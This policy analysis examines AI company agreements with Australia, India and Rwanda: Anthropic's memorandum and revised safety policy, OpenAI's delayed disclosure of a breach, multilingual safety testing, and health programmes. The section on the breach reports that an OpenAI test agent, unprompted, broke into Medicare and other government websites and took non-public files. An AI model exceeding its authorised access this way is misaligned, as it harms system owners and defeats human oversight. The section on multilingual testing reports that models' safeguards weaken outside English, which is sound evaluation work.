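Officials also planned to discuss how Anthropic would report a crisis that threatened public safety. Any procedure they agreed on did not become a legal duty. Kaye reports in *OpenAI et Anthropic déclarent à l'Australie qu'elles seraient favorables à des règles* that in October, OpenAI and Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry they would support a law requiring them to report data breaches by their AI agents. They acknowledged that they could still choose whether to alert the authorities. By then, OpenAI had taken three months to tell Australia about a breach of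 its own.

### A company policy as a national model

A comprehensive rewrite of the RSP, which officials were due to discuss, took effect on 24 February 2026, five weeks before the signing. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on risk reports and published plans for safety work.

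In the visible parts of the ministers' brief, officials do not mention the recent rewrite, in which Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise, though they may have discussed it in the pages they withheld. They described Anthropic as a company that "positions itself as a safety-focused AI developer" and that publishes its approach to managing risk. The word "positions" suggests some caution.

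A reasonable argument for the rewrite is that if one careful company stops, less careful competitors may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But under the new policy, the pledge to pause no longer applies when competition is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Unlike a company, a government can impose the same condition on every developer that sells in its market, so a pause there would not give any of them an advantage over the others. Australia cannot stop a company from training a model in California, but it could refuse to let anyone offer the model to Australians until the safeguards were ready. A country that borrowed from the RSP would therefore have little reason to include the exception for close competition.

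How a country borrows a company's commitments also matters. If Australia had copied the old pledge into its own rules in 2025, it would still have a rule about pausing, whatever Anthropic did afterwards. If it had instead required developers to follow their own published policies, the Australian rule would have weakened on 24 February without any decision by an Australian official.

The second approach is still possible. On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for mandatory protections, enforced by a new regulator. Companies that develop frontier AI would have to publish safety and security frameworks and allow independent evaluation of their models, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government has not yet published a draft law. If the law lets companies decide what the frameworks contain, the regulator will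 have no grounds to object when a company drops a promise. If parliament or the regulator sets minimum contents, companies will be able to add to them but not go below them.

### The withheld passages

Because of the redactions, it is unclear who proposed most of the clauses. The only copy of the memorandum in the released files has the same clauses as the published text, with the signature lines blank. The files refer to a February draft and a tracked version from March, but neither is readable, so outsiders cannot tell whether Australia asked for early access to models and Anthropic refused, or whether Australia never asked. In the February brief, the text describing the aim of a safety commitment breaks off after a comma. The missing words might be a request for access or something different.

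Most of what Anthropic wanted is also missing. The February brief has a heading for the company's aims, but everything beneath it is blacked out. The April brief lists two aims. The first was to discuss Amodei's views on AI and opportunities for investment, and the second is withheld. Officials withheld the remaining quarter-hour of the technical meeting on national security grounds. They also withheld all of a document called "Engagement Architecture", which, judging by its title, may explain how the two sides meant to work together after signing.

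The parties were discussing a confidentiality deed alongside the memorandum, but the files do not show whether they signed it. Such a deed would make sense if Anthropic planned to share details of unreleased models. It could also keep the results of joint work from the public, including results unflattering to the company.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting Brief MB26-000140* (2026) is the same ministers' brief with different redactions, and it shows a line that the industry department had withheld. According to that line, Anthropic had indicated that Australia was high on its list of places to build data centres. The withheld line was not especially important, because companies often tell governments this kind of thing and Anthropic had already announced that it was exploring more computing capacity in Australia.

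### Objections and the government's case

Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, was one of two critics who responded on the day of the signing. She welcomed the memorandum as a sign of leadership but wanted stronger action. She said it was largely concerned with existential risks such as loss of control or biological weapons, and neglected scams, misinformation and the effect of AI on children's thinking. She was right that it contains nothing specific on those three harms, but it does not mention loss of control or biological weapons either, and much of it is about business and investment.

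Chaney made a stronger point about money. She said Australia's AI Safety Institute receives less than one-fifteenth of the annual funding of its British counterpart. An institute of that size could learn from Anthropic's briefings, but it would struggle to do the weeks of expert testing that Britain can, even if the company handed over every model. Chaney also wanted a law on automated decisions in government, citing Robodebt, a scheme in which Australia used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments that many people did not owe. The memorandum encourages the public service to adopt AI but adds no such safeguard.

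Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, objected that safe Anthropic models would not be enough if those from Google, OpenAI and others were unsafe. He also urged the government to provide real funding rather than rely on a memorandum with no legal force. His concern about other companies proved justified later in the year, when a breach involving an OpenAI agent alarmed Australia.

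*New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) described the memorandum as the first arrangement under the national plan, and officials told ministers that Australia was open to agreements with other companies. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, said the memorandum showed that Australia was open for business where investment matched its priorities and values. Openness to other companies is a fair answer to the complaint that one company is not enough, provided that more agreements follow. It doesn't address Chaney's point about the institute's funding, which Australia could increase without Anthropic's help.

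Ayres also said the two sides were "securing investment into Australia's energy grid". At that point Anthropic had not committed to building anything in Australia.

Some later criticism was about a different proposal, an alleged plan to give AI companies an exception to copyright law in return for at least $50 billion of investment in data centres. Senator David Pocock called it "the ultimate dirty deal". Ministers rejected his description as inaccurate.

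### After the signing

Anthropic immediately announced some projects, giving A$3 million in Claude credits to the Australian National University, the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Curtin University. The projects include diagnosing rare diseases in children and teaching computing. They may do a lot of good, but they are applications of AI rather than research into its safety, and the credits can be spent only on Anthropic's product.

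The institute and Anthropic do not appear to have published a joint evaluation by mid-November 2026, though they may have exchanged information privately, particularly if the confidentiality deed is in force. More detail is public about the institute's agreement with its British counterpart. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that it provides for joint research and staff exchanges. This agreement may be the better way for Australian officials to learn how to test a model.

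Neither agreement gives either institute guaranteed access to models for testing. The British institute wrote in September that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Reports that month claimed that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was finished. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in the Indian Express, covered both in October, when Britain announced that it was testing the latest generation of models. If Anthropic's statement was accurate, Australia's institute could not have had Mythos 5.1 in September either. A promise from Anthropic to share its models would be worth less if Washington could suspend it.

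Australia did get the investment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre* reported that on 16 September Anthropic signed an agreement for its first Australian data centre, in Queensland, which should open in 2027. The planned campus has a capacity of 2.16 gigawatts. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre* reported that its Singaporean developer, Zerra DC, expects to buy renewable power and pay for its own grid connection. These terms match parts of the Expectations, but they may not have resulted from the memorandum, because the Expectations apply to all large developers. Companies could also get computing capacity in Australia without a memorandum, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it made a deal for a data centre in Sydney.

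The Expectations may last longer than the memorandum. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in August that his government would seek national laws setting minimum standards for data centres' use of water and energy. If parliament passes them, Anthropic will have to meet those standards whether or not it still values its agreement with Australia.

The Queensland centre is for running models, not training them, according to a source cited in the Free Press Journal's report. Anthropic's earlier proposal would have made Australia its second-largest training base after the United States, according to Mondaq's *The Copyright Stalemate Deepens As Albanese Centralises AI Policy*. The government still wants investment in training, and Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026) reported that the country's cyber chief was pressing both Anthropic and OpenAI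 for it. To get it, Australia will probably have to settle the copyright question that the memorandum left out.

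## Australia and OpenAI: a breach and a late warning

OpenAI launched its Australian programme four months before Anthropic signed its memorandum with the government. By mid-2026 OpenAI also had an office in Sydney and staff who wrote regularly to ministers' advisers. In June one of its AI agents (models that can carry out multi-step tasks without supervision) broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI sent its warning twelve weeks later, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

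### A programme without a duty to warn

OpenAI for Australia began on 5 December 2025 as the first OpenAI for Countries programme in the Asia-Pacific. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had signed an MoU with NEXTDC to plan and run a large AI data-centre campus in Eastern Creek, Sydney. The Commonwealth Bank and the retail groups Coles and Wesfarmers would use OpenAI's courses to train more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses. Start-ups could each get up to US$15,000 in credits for OpenAI's models and advice from its engineers.

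About a million of the 1.2 million in the training figure are small-business customers of the Commonwealth Bank, which promised only to make the modules available to them.

The Australian government is not a party to any of these arrangements. Safety comes up once in the announcement, as a topic for start-up workshops. OpenAI did not promise to report incidents to the government, name an emergency contact or let officials test its models. Anthropic's memorandum at least provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

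The Sydney office opened the same week, and its main purpose was commercial. Technology Decisions' *OpenAI opens Australian office* reported that the local team would initially help customers, partners and users get more out of ChatGPT and other products. OpenAI's advertisement for a Sydney post, *Partner Director, ANZ*, describes a team that builds partnerships and contributes to revenue growth. Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company's 'code red' call* reported that Australia was already among OpenAI's ten largest markets for paid subscriptions. But OpenAI also had policy staff working on Australia, who knew how to reach ministers.

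### Nine months of emails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has released correspondence with OpenAI from May 2025 to February 2026. In the first email, a lobbyist for OpenAI asked Tim Ayres, the industry minister, to meet Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, to discuss OpenAI for Countries. Ayres later agreed to meet OpenAI's chief economist at Parliament House on 30 June 2025. Officials suggested that he ask about OpenAI's economic plan for Australia, possible joint work on health care and disaster management, and the energy and water that data centres use. None of the suggested questions was about testing models or reporting incidents.

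That August Kate Pounder, who worked on policy for OpenAI in Australia, told Ayres's office in confidence that the company would open an office there, and offered Ayres the chance to comment. On 1 December, the evening before the National AI Plan was released, one of his senior advisers sent her a copy under embargo, and she replied six minutes later. That week she also sent ministers' staff the draft announcement of OpenAI for Australia, then a revised version that no longer had space for a government quote. In February the two sides spent a few days, including a weekend, arranging for Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, to meet an OpenAI executive at a summit in India.

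One of these exchanges was about safety. In October 2025 Pounder sent an adviser a brief on new protections for under-18s in ChatGPT, including parental controls, "in case this is raised with you". She had also sent it to another minister's office, and she offered a fuller briefing from OpenAI's product safety team. OpenAI's policy staff could therefore get safety information to the right people quickly. But the brief described improvements the company had already announced, and staff are usually happier to pass on good news than bad.

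Officials withheld dozens of pages as confidential or commercially valuable. The withheld pages may include proposals for a formal agreement, possibly with safety terms, but neither side has announced such an agreement.

### What the agent accessed

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, OpenAI asked the model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. When the model could not find the figure, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service without being told to. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance, and researchers use the portal to look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

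The model viewed statistics and internal files that were not public, and it left its own files on the server. It did not get patient records, because the portal does not hold them. Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the site contained no individual claims, bank details or medical histories. He called the information "not particularly sensitive", according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

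OpenAI's models also accessed the websites of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. They obtained survey totals from the Victorian department, and system settings and logs from the New South Wales bureau. The material they downloaded from the institute appears to have been public already. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies. It later reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

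Accounts conflict on whether the model took login credentials from the Medicare portal. OpenAI wrote in its first warning that it had found no evidence of this. But Stanciuc, reporting on the company's apology later in September, listed credentials among the things the model stole. If she is right, the warning gave false reassurance, which officials repeated in a brief for their minister.

### Ninety-seven days

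Published dates for the breach differ by a day, mostly because Sydney was 17 hours ahead of San Francisco for much of the year.

| Event | Date in Australia | Date in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, around 4–5 am | 18 June |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | 9 September |
| The prime minister discloses the breach | 24 September | 23 September |
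| OpenAI publishes its apology | 29 September | 28 September |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email, which puts them 84 days apart. The gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian. KBIA reported that he dated the breach to 18 July, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the other accounts give June.

The most detailed timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age reported that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. The team was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, work that OpenAI had begun after its agents broke into the American company Hugging Face in July.

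OpenAI then waited four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. It was reasonable to check the facts before saying that its own product was responsible for a break-in. But with an earlier warning, Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have taken the portal offline while OpenAI checked, and searched its own records for things OpenAI could not see.

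During those weeks, in early September, Deputy Prime Minister Marles travelled to California to discuss Australian collaboration on advanced models with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). Marles later said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Altman may not have known about it, which would mean that OpenAI's security team had not told him about a break-in at an Australian government website before he met the country's deputy prime minister.

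OpenAI sent the email of 10 September to an address where the public can report security weaknesses. It described what it had found and offered to brief Services Australia and supply evidence. The agency checked the inbox once a day and did not see the email until the afternoon of 11 September, nearly 36 hours after it arrived. Its security staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They rated the impact as low. That evening they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

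Gallagher's advisers heard about the breach on 17 September. The offices of Albanese, Marles and several other ministers heard on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. The AI Safety Institute also found out that day, after one of Gallagher's staff asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The staff member suggested giving the institute some advice by Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Officials were handling the first known breach of a government system by an AI agent, but they did not think of the institute until more than a week after the warning, and then partly to avoid embarrassment.

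Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they did. On 18 September Garrett McDonald, head of information security at Services Australia, said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed, but Albanese announced the breach first, in New York after a phone call with Altman. Two days earlier, Australia had joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of the most advanced models.

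Australians therefore waited 97 days to hear of the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it and about 29 more to report it, and the government took the last 14. A vague first notice caused part of the government's delay. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Still, a dedicated contact point would probably have saved several days, and Australia could have set one up without OpenAI's help.

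### Kwon's apology and the promised changes

Parliament's committee on AI wanted to question Altman, who declined and sent Kwon. At the hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Kwon apologised for the breaches and for how OpenAI had handled them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quoted him saying the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

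Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and keep them updated. It was also extending its review of agents' past activity back to November 2025 and adding more monitoring while it trained new models. The monitoring may be the most useful change, because a promise to report breaches immediately doesn't shorten the weeks in which the company hasn't noticed one.

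A week before the hearing, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) had also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify and disclose such incidents. OpenAI would fund a task force with independent Australian experts, due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reported that the company would also offer Australian government and industry bodies technical help and credits from its cyber-defence fund. The help may be valuable, but accepting it could make agencies more dependent on the company whose model had broken into one of them.

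At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had nothing to report, so the hearing could not show whether it would have reported that quickly, and its memorandum does not require it to.

OpenAI was in a weak position to oppose the mandatory reporting law that both companies supported at the hearing, but it would also benefit from such a law. If every developer has to report its agents' break-ins, the first to report no longer looks uniquely careless.

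### What a reporting law would have to cover

Albanese set up a task force under his own department, separate from OpenAI's, to look for gaps in the law and establish whether OpenAI had broken it. Australian law already prohibits computer intrusion. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged governments to consider enforcing such laws before writing new ones. Government sources thought early on that OpenAI had probably not broken the law, according to a report by Australia's ABC relayed in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

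Charlton said companies should report incidents promptly, fully and to the right place, and that OpenAI had done none of these. The government wants to tighten reporting requirements, hold developers responsible when their agents act on their own, and increase penalties.

Walayat Hussain, who directs an AI research laboratory at the Australian Catholic University, proposed that companies should have to notify the government within 72 hours when a model enters government systems without permission. If that deadline had run from the date of OpenAI's internal record, the warning would have been due by 15 August, almost four weeks before it came. The rule would not have made OpenAI notice the breach sooner. On its own, it could even give a careless company a small advantage, because a company that never reviews its agents' activity has nothing to report. Hussain also wanted companies to keep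 logs of what their agents access and to produce them on request, which would make it harder for a company to remain unaware of what its agents do.

A 72-hour rule also needs someone in the government to receive the report, and Hussain proposed a dedicated contact. Otherwise, a company could meet the deadline by emailing an agency on a Friday night, and the agency might not read the report until Monday. Australia could name the contact now without passing a law.

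In September Charlton expected to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. After the government announced its plans for mandatory protections in November, Information Age reported that the government intended to introduce the legislation in 2027, so the bill's introduction may have slipped. The government does not appear to have published a draft by late November. Unless an existing rule covers the case, a company that discovers a similar breach before a law is in force can wait as long as OpenAI did and risk mainly its reputation.

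### A failed channel or a faster apology?

On one reading, the partnership failed as a safety channel. OpenAI had people who could get an answer from a minister's office within minutes, an office in Sydney, and a chief executive in conversation with the deputy prime minister, but it used none of them to pass on the warning. However, a team in San Francisco may simply have followed custom, since security researchers usually report a weakness to the inbox an organisation provides for this purpose. Colleagues with contacts in Canberra may not have known about the weakness.

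This explanation is a better excuse for individuals than for the company. It also suggests that "failed" is slightly the wrong word, because OpenAI never designed the partnership to deliver warnings. The staff built relationships for investment, announcements and sales, and those relationships worked well for these purposes. If OpenAI had also wanted to use them to pass on bad news, it could have told its security team to inform the Australian policy staff whenever a model touched an Australian system.

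On a more favourable reading, existing relations helped once the breach was known. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team the day after it learned of the incident, then helped schedule a call with the security team in San Francisco. Altman spoke to Albanese directly. OpenAI apologised five days after the disclosure, and Kwon, who had sought a meeting with Ayres more than a year earlier, flew in to testify a week later.

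OpenAI's relations with the government probably made some of this easier, but the company had other reasons to hurry. Albanese had rebuked it in front of the world's press, ministers had raised the possibility of a criminal offence, and parliament was asking for Altman by name. Any company with as many Australian customers would have felt this pressure, with or without a national programme. The relations also didn't speed up every notification. OpenAI told the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency, only on 24 September, two weeks after it had emailed Services Australia.

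The partnership deserves even less credit for the general change in how OpenAI reports incidents. By 18 September the company had announced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation. According to news coverage quoted by one of Gallagher's staff, OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The framework was not specific to Australia, and OpenAI announced it before Albanese's public complaint and only two days after the Signals Directorate first contacted the company. It more likely grew out of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's other incidents. OpenAI's later promise to notify organisations at once, even with partial information, does look like a response to Albanese. If so, the company made that promise because the host government complained publicly, not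 because the partnership worked.

On this evidence, the first reading explains the late warning well, while the second explains at most part of what followed. Comparing Australia with other countries would help settle the matter. OpenAI's review covered activity around the world, so the company could publish when it discovered the incident at each affected organisation, when it first gave notice and what address it used. If organisations in countries without an OpenAI programme received equally slow emails, and equally quick apologies once the news broke, the Australian partnership made no difference. If OpenAI put things right faster in partner countries, after allowing for market size and press coverage, that would support the favourable reading.

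OpenAI's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September would show whether anyone in its Sydney office knew. If the local staff knew and kept quiet, they put the company's interests ahead of warning the government. If they urged headquarters in San Francisco to tell the government sooner and lost the argument, the channel existed but had too little influence. If nobody told them, OpenAI could fix much of the problem by adding one line to its security procedures. The government could help by releasing any correspondence between ministers' offices and OpenAI's policy staff from the same weeks. The industry department's release ends in February 2026, and the papers Gallagher tabled mostly cover how officials responded after the warning arrived.

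## India and Rwanda: local languages and unequal bargaining power

Australia has enough paying customers that an OpenAI executive flew in to apologise within two weeks of the government's complaint. India has far more users than Australia, while Rwanda, with about 14 million people, has far fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic began or expanded work in the two countries in early 2026. Developers have tested their models much less in the languages most Indians and Rwandans speak than in English.

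### What the companies do in India

OpenAI launched OpenAI for India on 18 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi. OpenAI (2026) said it would be the first customer of a data-centre business run by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), taking 100 megawatts of capacity at first and possibly 1 gigawatt later. The Tata group plans to give ChatGPT to its employees, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS, and Indian universities and colleges will get more than 100,000 ChatGPT Edu licences. OpenAI had an office in New Delhi and planned to open two more that year, in Mumbai and Bengaluru. More than 100 million people in India already used ChatGPT every week.

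As in Australia, OpenAI's partners are companies and institutions rather than the national government. The company does expect the data centre to handle some government work and to meet rules on where data must stay. Its announcement contains nothing about testing models or reporting incidents.

Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru the same month. India is the second-largest market for its Claude chatbot, after the United States, and Anthropic said its annualised revenue there had doubled since October 2025. Many of its Indian customers are businesses such as Air India, but some of the work has a public purpose. The group Adalat AI uses Claude for a WhatsApp helpline that tells people, in Indian languages, the status of their court cases. India has 50 million pending cases, and people can wait months for news of theirs.

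Anthropic works with the Indian government on citizen services and cyber defence. In late 2026 it announced a laboratory in India that should start work in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services*, a small team of engineers will apply existing Claude models to problems that Indian institutions have chosen, perhaps starting with websites for paying property tax. The laboratory is meant to find good uses for Claude, and Anthropic did not list safety testing among its tasks.

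In August Anthropic removed an obstacle for Indian banks and government bodies that have to keep their data in the country. Republic World's *Anthropic to Bring AI Processing to India, Announces New Partnerships* reported that customers would be able to have Claude handle their requests entirely on servers in India, through Amazon's cloud. Lakshmi T (2026) pointed out in *Explained* that Anthropic rents this capacity. As in the Emirates, local servers do not give India control over the model.

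### A promise to test in more languages

The Delhi summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the series' shift from the existential risks of frontier models to AI's effects in the real world. The companies' promises in Delhi reflected the same shift.

On 19 February India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, they made two voluntary promises:

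1. To publish anonymised data on how people use AI, before the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.
2. To improve how they test models across languages, cultures and local uses.

The Asia Group mentions no deadline for the second promise. Companies will probably report their progress through existing channels, such as the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework. TIME noted that the commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks. India's technology ministry said that data on AI use could help governments reduce risks from technological change, such as the effects on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. A company could keep the language promise by testing its model's farming advice in Marathi without testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests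 in that language.

Anthropic has started on the first kind of test. In February it said it was working with Karya, an Indian company that collects and checks language data, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to test models on farming and law. It intended to make the tests public. By August native speakers working with Karya had tried Claude on farming questions in seven Indian languages, but Republic World reported that Anthropic had not shared detailed results. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is now built for India* reported that the company presented the Karya work as part of meeting its summit commitments. Neither the finished tests nor the results appear to have come out by late 2026.

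OpenAI had released its own test, IndQA, in November 2025, before it made the promise. IndQA contains questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, so it measures what a model knows rather than whether it behaves safely.

The promise on usage data was easier to keep, at least for Anthropic. Business Standard's *Anthropic to launch frontier AI lab in India to support development goals* reported that the company shares Indian figures through its Economic Index, which it was already publishing before the summit.

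Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcomed the language promise as a massive step but feared that it would become a box-ticking exercise. Jhalak Kakkar, one of the authors, runs a research centre on communication policy at National Law University Delhi. Kakkar and the other authors want evaluators to be independent of the companies and companies to publish detailed results from their internal tests. They argue that a company that chooses its own evaluators still lacks the scrutiny that a wider range of outsiders would provide.

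Karya sells both evaluations and training data, and its website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and the Indian government among the organisations that trust it. This doesn't make its results wrong, and few other organisations can find native speakers of so many Indian languages. But Karya, like Britain's institute, has a reason to be tactful with developers, so it matters that Anthropic publish the tests and let others repeat them.

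### Why safeguards may be weaker outside English

Much of the text that developers train their models on is English. If most of the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests are also in English, the model has to generalise from them to other languages. It often can, because it has learned which sentences in different languages mean the same thing, but it learns this less reliably for languages with little training text. In those languages, the model may miss what makes a request dangerous or fail to recognise an idiom that a distressed teenager would use.

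Developers' tests and separate filters can have the same weakness. A developer that mostly tests in English may never find out that its safeguards work less well in Bengali. A model can also wrongly refuse a harmless question because it has misread a word.

Translating English tests solves only part of the problem. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test written for Americans and translated into Hindi might include no questions about it, so a model could get full marks even though no one had checked the advice Indian patients are most likely to need.

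In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, the international network of AI safety institutes tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, which is spoken in southern India. It used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model both judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge did not always agree with the humans. This disagreement is a problem for developers because testing in dozens of languages is affordable mainly if a model can judge the answers.

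The exercise is good evidence that a model that is safe in one language isn't necessarily safe in another. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, which the institutes did not test. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. The ten languages tested did not include Kinyarwanda, which nearly all Rwandans speak.

Studies of Indian languages are larger but mostly measure how useful or accurate the answers are. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, evaluated models in 11 languages. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the team first interviewed civil society organisations about what people ask in fields such as health care and farming. Karya's workers, who knew the local languages and culture, then helped to write more than 25,000 questions, and people made over 100,000 manual assessments of the answers. The researchers work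 for Microsoft, Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, so the study is not fully independent of the industry either. However, its method deals with the tuberculosis problem because the questions start from local needs.

*BhashaBench V1* (2025) tested at least 29 models on questions from Indian government and professional exams in farming, law, finance and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. The models did better on the 52,494 questions in English than on the 21,672 in Hindi. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of written text, so the gap is likely to be wider for languages with less text, such as Kinyarwanda. A wrong answer about a crop may cost a farmer money, but a wrong answer in a clinic is a safety problem even if the model has refused every dangerous request.

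### Rwanda's two health programmes

In 2026, Anthropic and the Rwandan government signed a three-year memorandum, which Anthropic called its first multi-sector agreement with an African government. The company will support the health ministry's work on eliminating cervical cancer and reducing malaria and deaths in childbirth. Government developers will get Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, along with training and usage credits. The memorandum also incorporates a 2025 education agreement, under which Rwandan educators received 2,000 licences for Claude Pro, the paid version, and public servants received AI training.

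OpenAI works in Rwanda through Horizon 1000, a health programme run with the Gates Foundation. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, with the aim of reaching 1,000 African clinics by 2028. HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that the programme starts in Rwanda and should then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. GeekWire reported that the tools will help health workers take patients' details, decide who needs care first, make referrals and look up medical information in local languages. The partners say the tools are meant to support health workers, not replace them.

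Anthropic is giving Rwanda credits and licences, but neither party has said what they are worth. GeekWire described the Horizon 1000 money as "up to" $50 million, which is at most $50,000 per clinic. Part of it is OpenAI's own technology, at a price that OpenAI presumably sets. The partners have not said how they divide the cost. They also haven't said who will pay for the clinics' devices, internet connections and nurses' time, though it will most likely be the Rwandan health system.

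A tool that records patients' details will collect information about their symptoms, pregnancies and perhaps HIV results. Rwandan data protection law will apply, but the companies have not said in their announcements where the records will be stored, whether the developers may learn from them, or whether the ministry will receive a copy in a form that another supplier could use. Indian customers can keep their Claude requests inside India, but neither company offered anything similar in its Rwandan announcement.

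**Who evaluates harm.** OpenAI promises to learn "openly" and to judge success by what improves care, but it names no evaluator and no date for results. Suppose a nurse describes in Kinyarwanda a pregnant woman with a headache and swollen hands, which can be signs of a dangerous rise in blood pressure. If the tool misinterprets a word and suggests rest, the woman may go home and become seriously ill. If the partners only counted consultations, they would record her visit as quick and successful. To find such cases, clinicians who speak Kinyarwanda would have to review a sample of the tool's advice, and someone would have to compare referrals and deaths with those in clinics without the tool. Horizon 1000 is well suited to this comparison because 1,000 clinics can't all start at once. If the partners chose at random which clinics went first, the others would provide a fair comparison at little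 extra cost.

Anthropic's memorandum with Rwanda lasts three years, and the company has not said how long the credits will last or what Rwanda would pay afterwards. When the credits end, software that civil servants have written with Claude Code will keep running, and they will keep their skills. But a public service that sends each citizen's question to Claude would stop unless the ministry paid for Claude or rebuilt the service around another model. For the clinics, the risk is that nurses get used to the tool and stop using the old paper procedures before the grant ends. African health ministries already knew that foreign support can end suddenly. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, noted that Horizon 1000 came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency.

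The full agreements may answer some of these questions, but both parties to the memorandum published summaries instead of its text.

### Dependence and the governments' reasons

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, warned of such arrangements years before they existed. Her *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) argues that Western AI is often unfit for African problems, and that importing it holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. Bhatia and colleagues similarly argue that discussion of how to build and govern language models takes place largely in rich countries and among states and companies, so most of the people who will use the models have little chance to shape them.

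The Rwandan government presents its agreement with Anthropic as the opposite of dependence. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, published by the Ministry of ICT and Innovation, refers to "strong country ownership" and describes training that should let institutions adopt AI sustainably. Paula Ingabire, the minister, said Rwanda wanted systems that would work at national scale and suit its context and priorities. Anthropic uses similar language about local autonomy. Neither account specifies what Rwanda would own. Under the published terms, it does not own the model and may not own the data.

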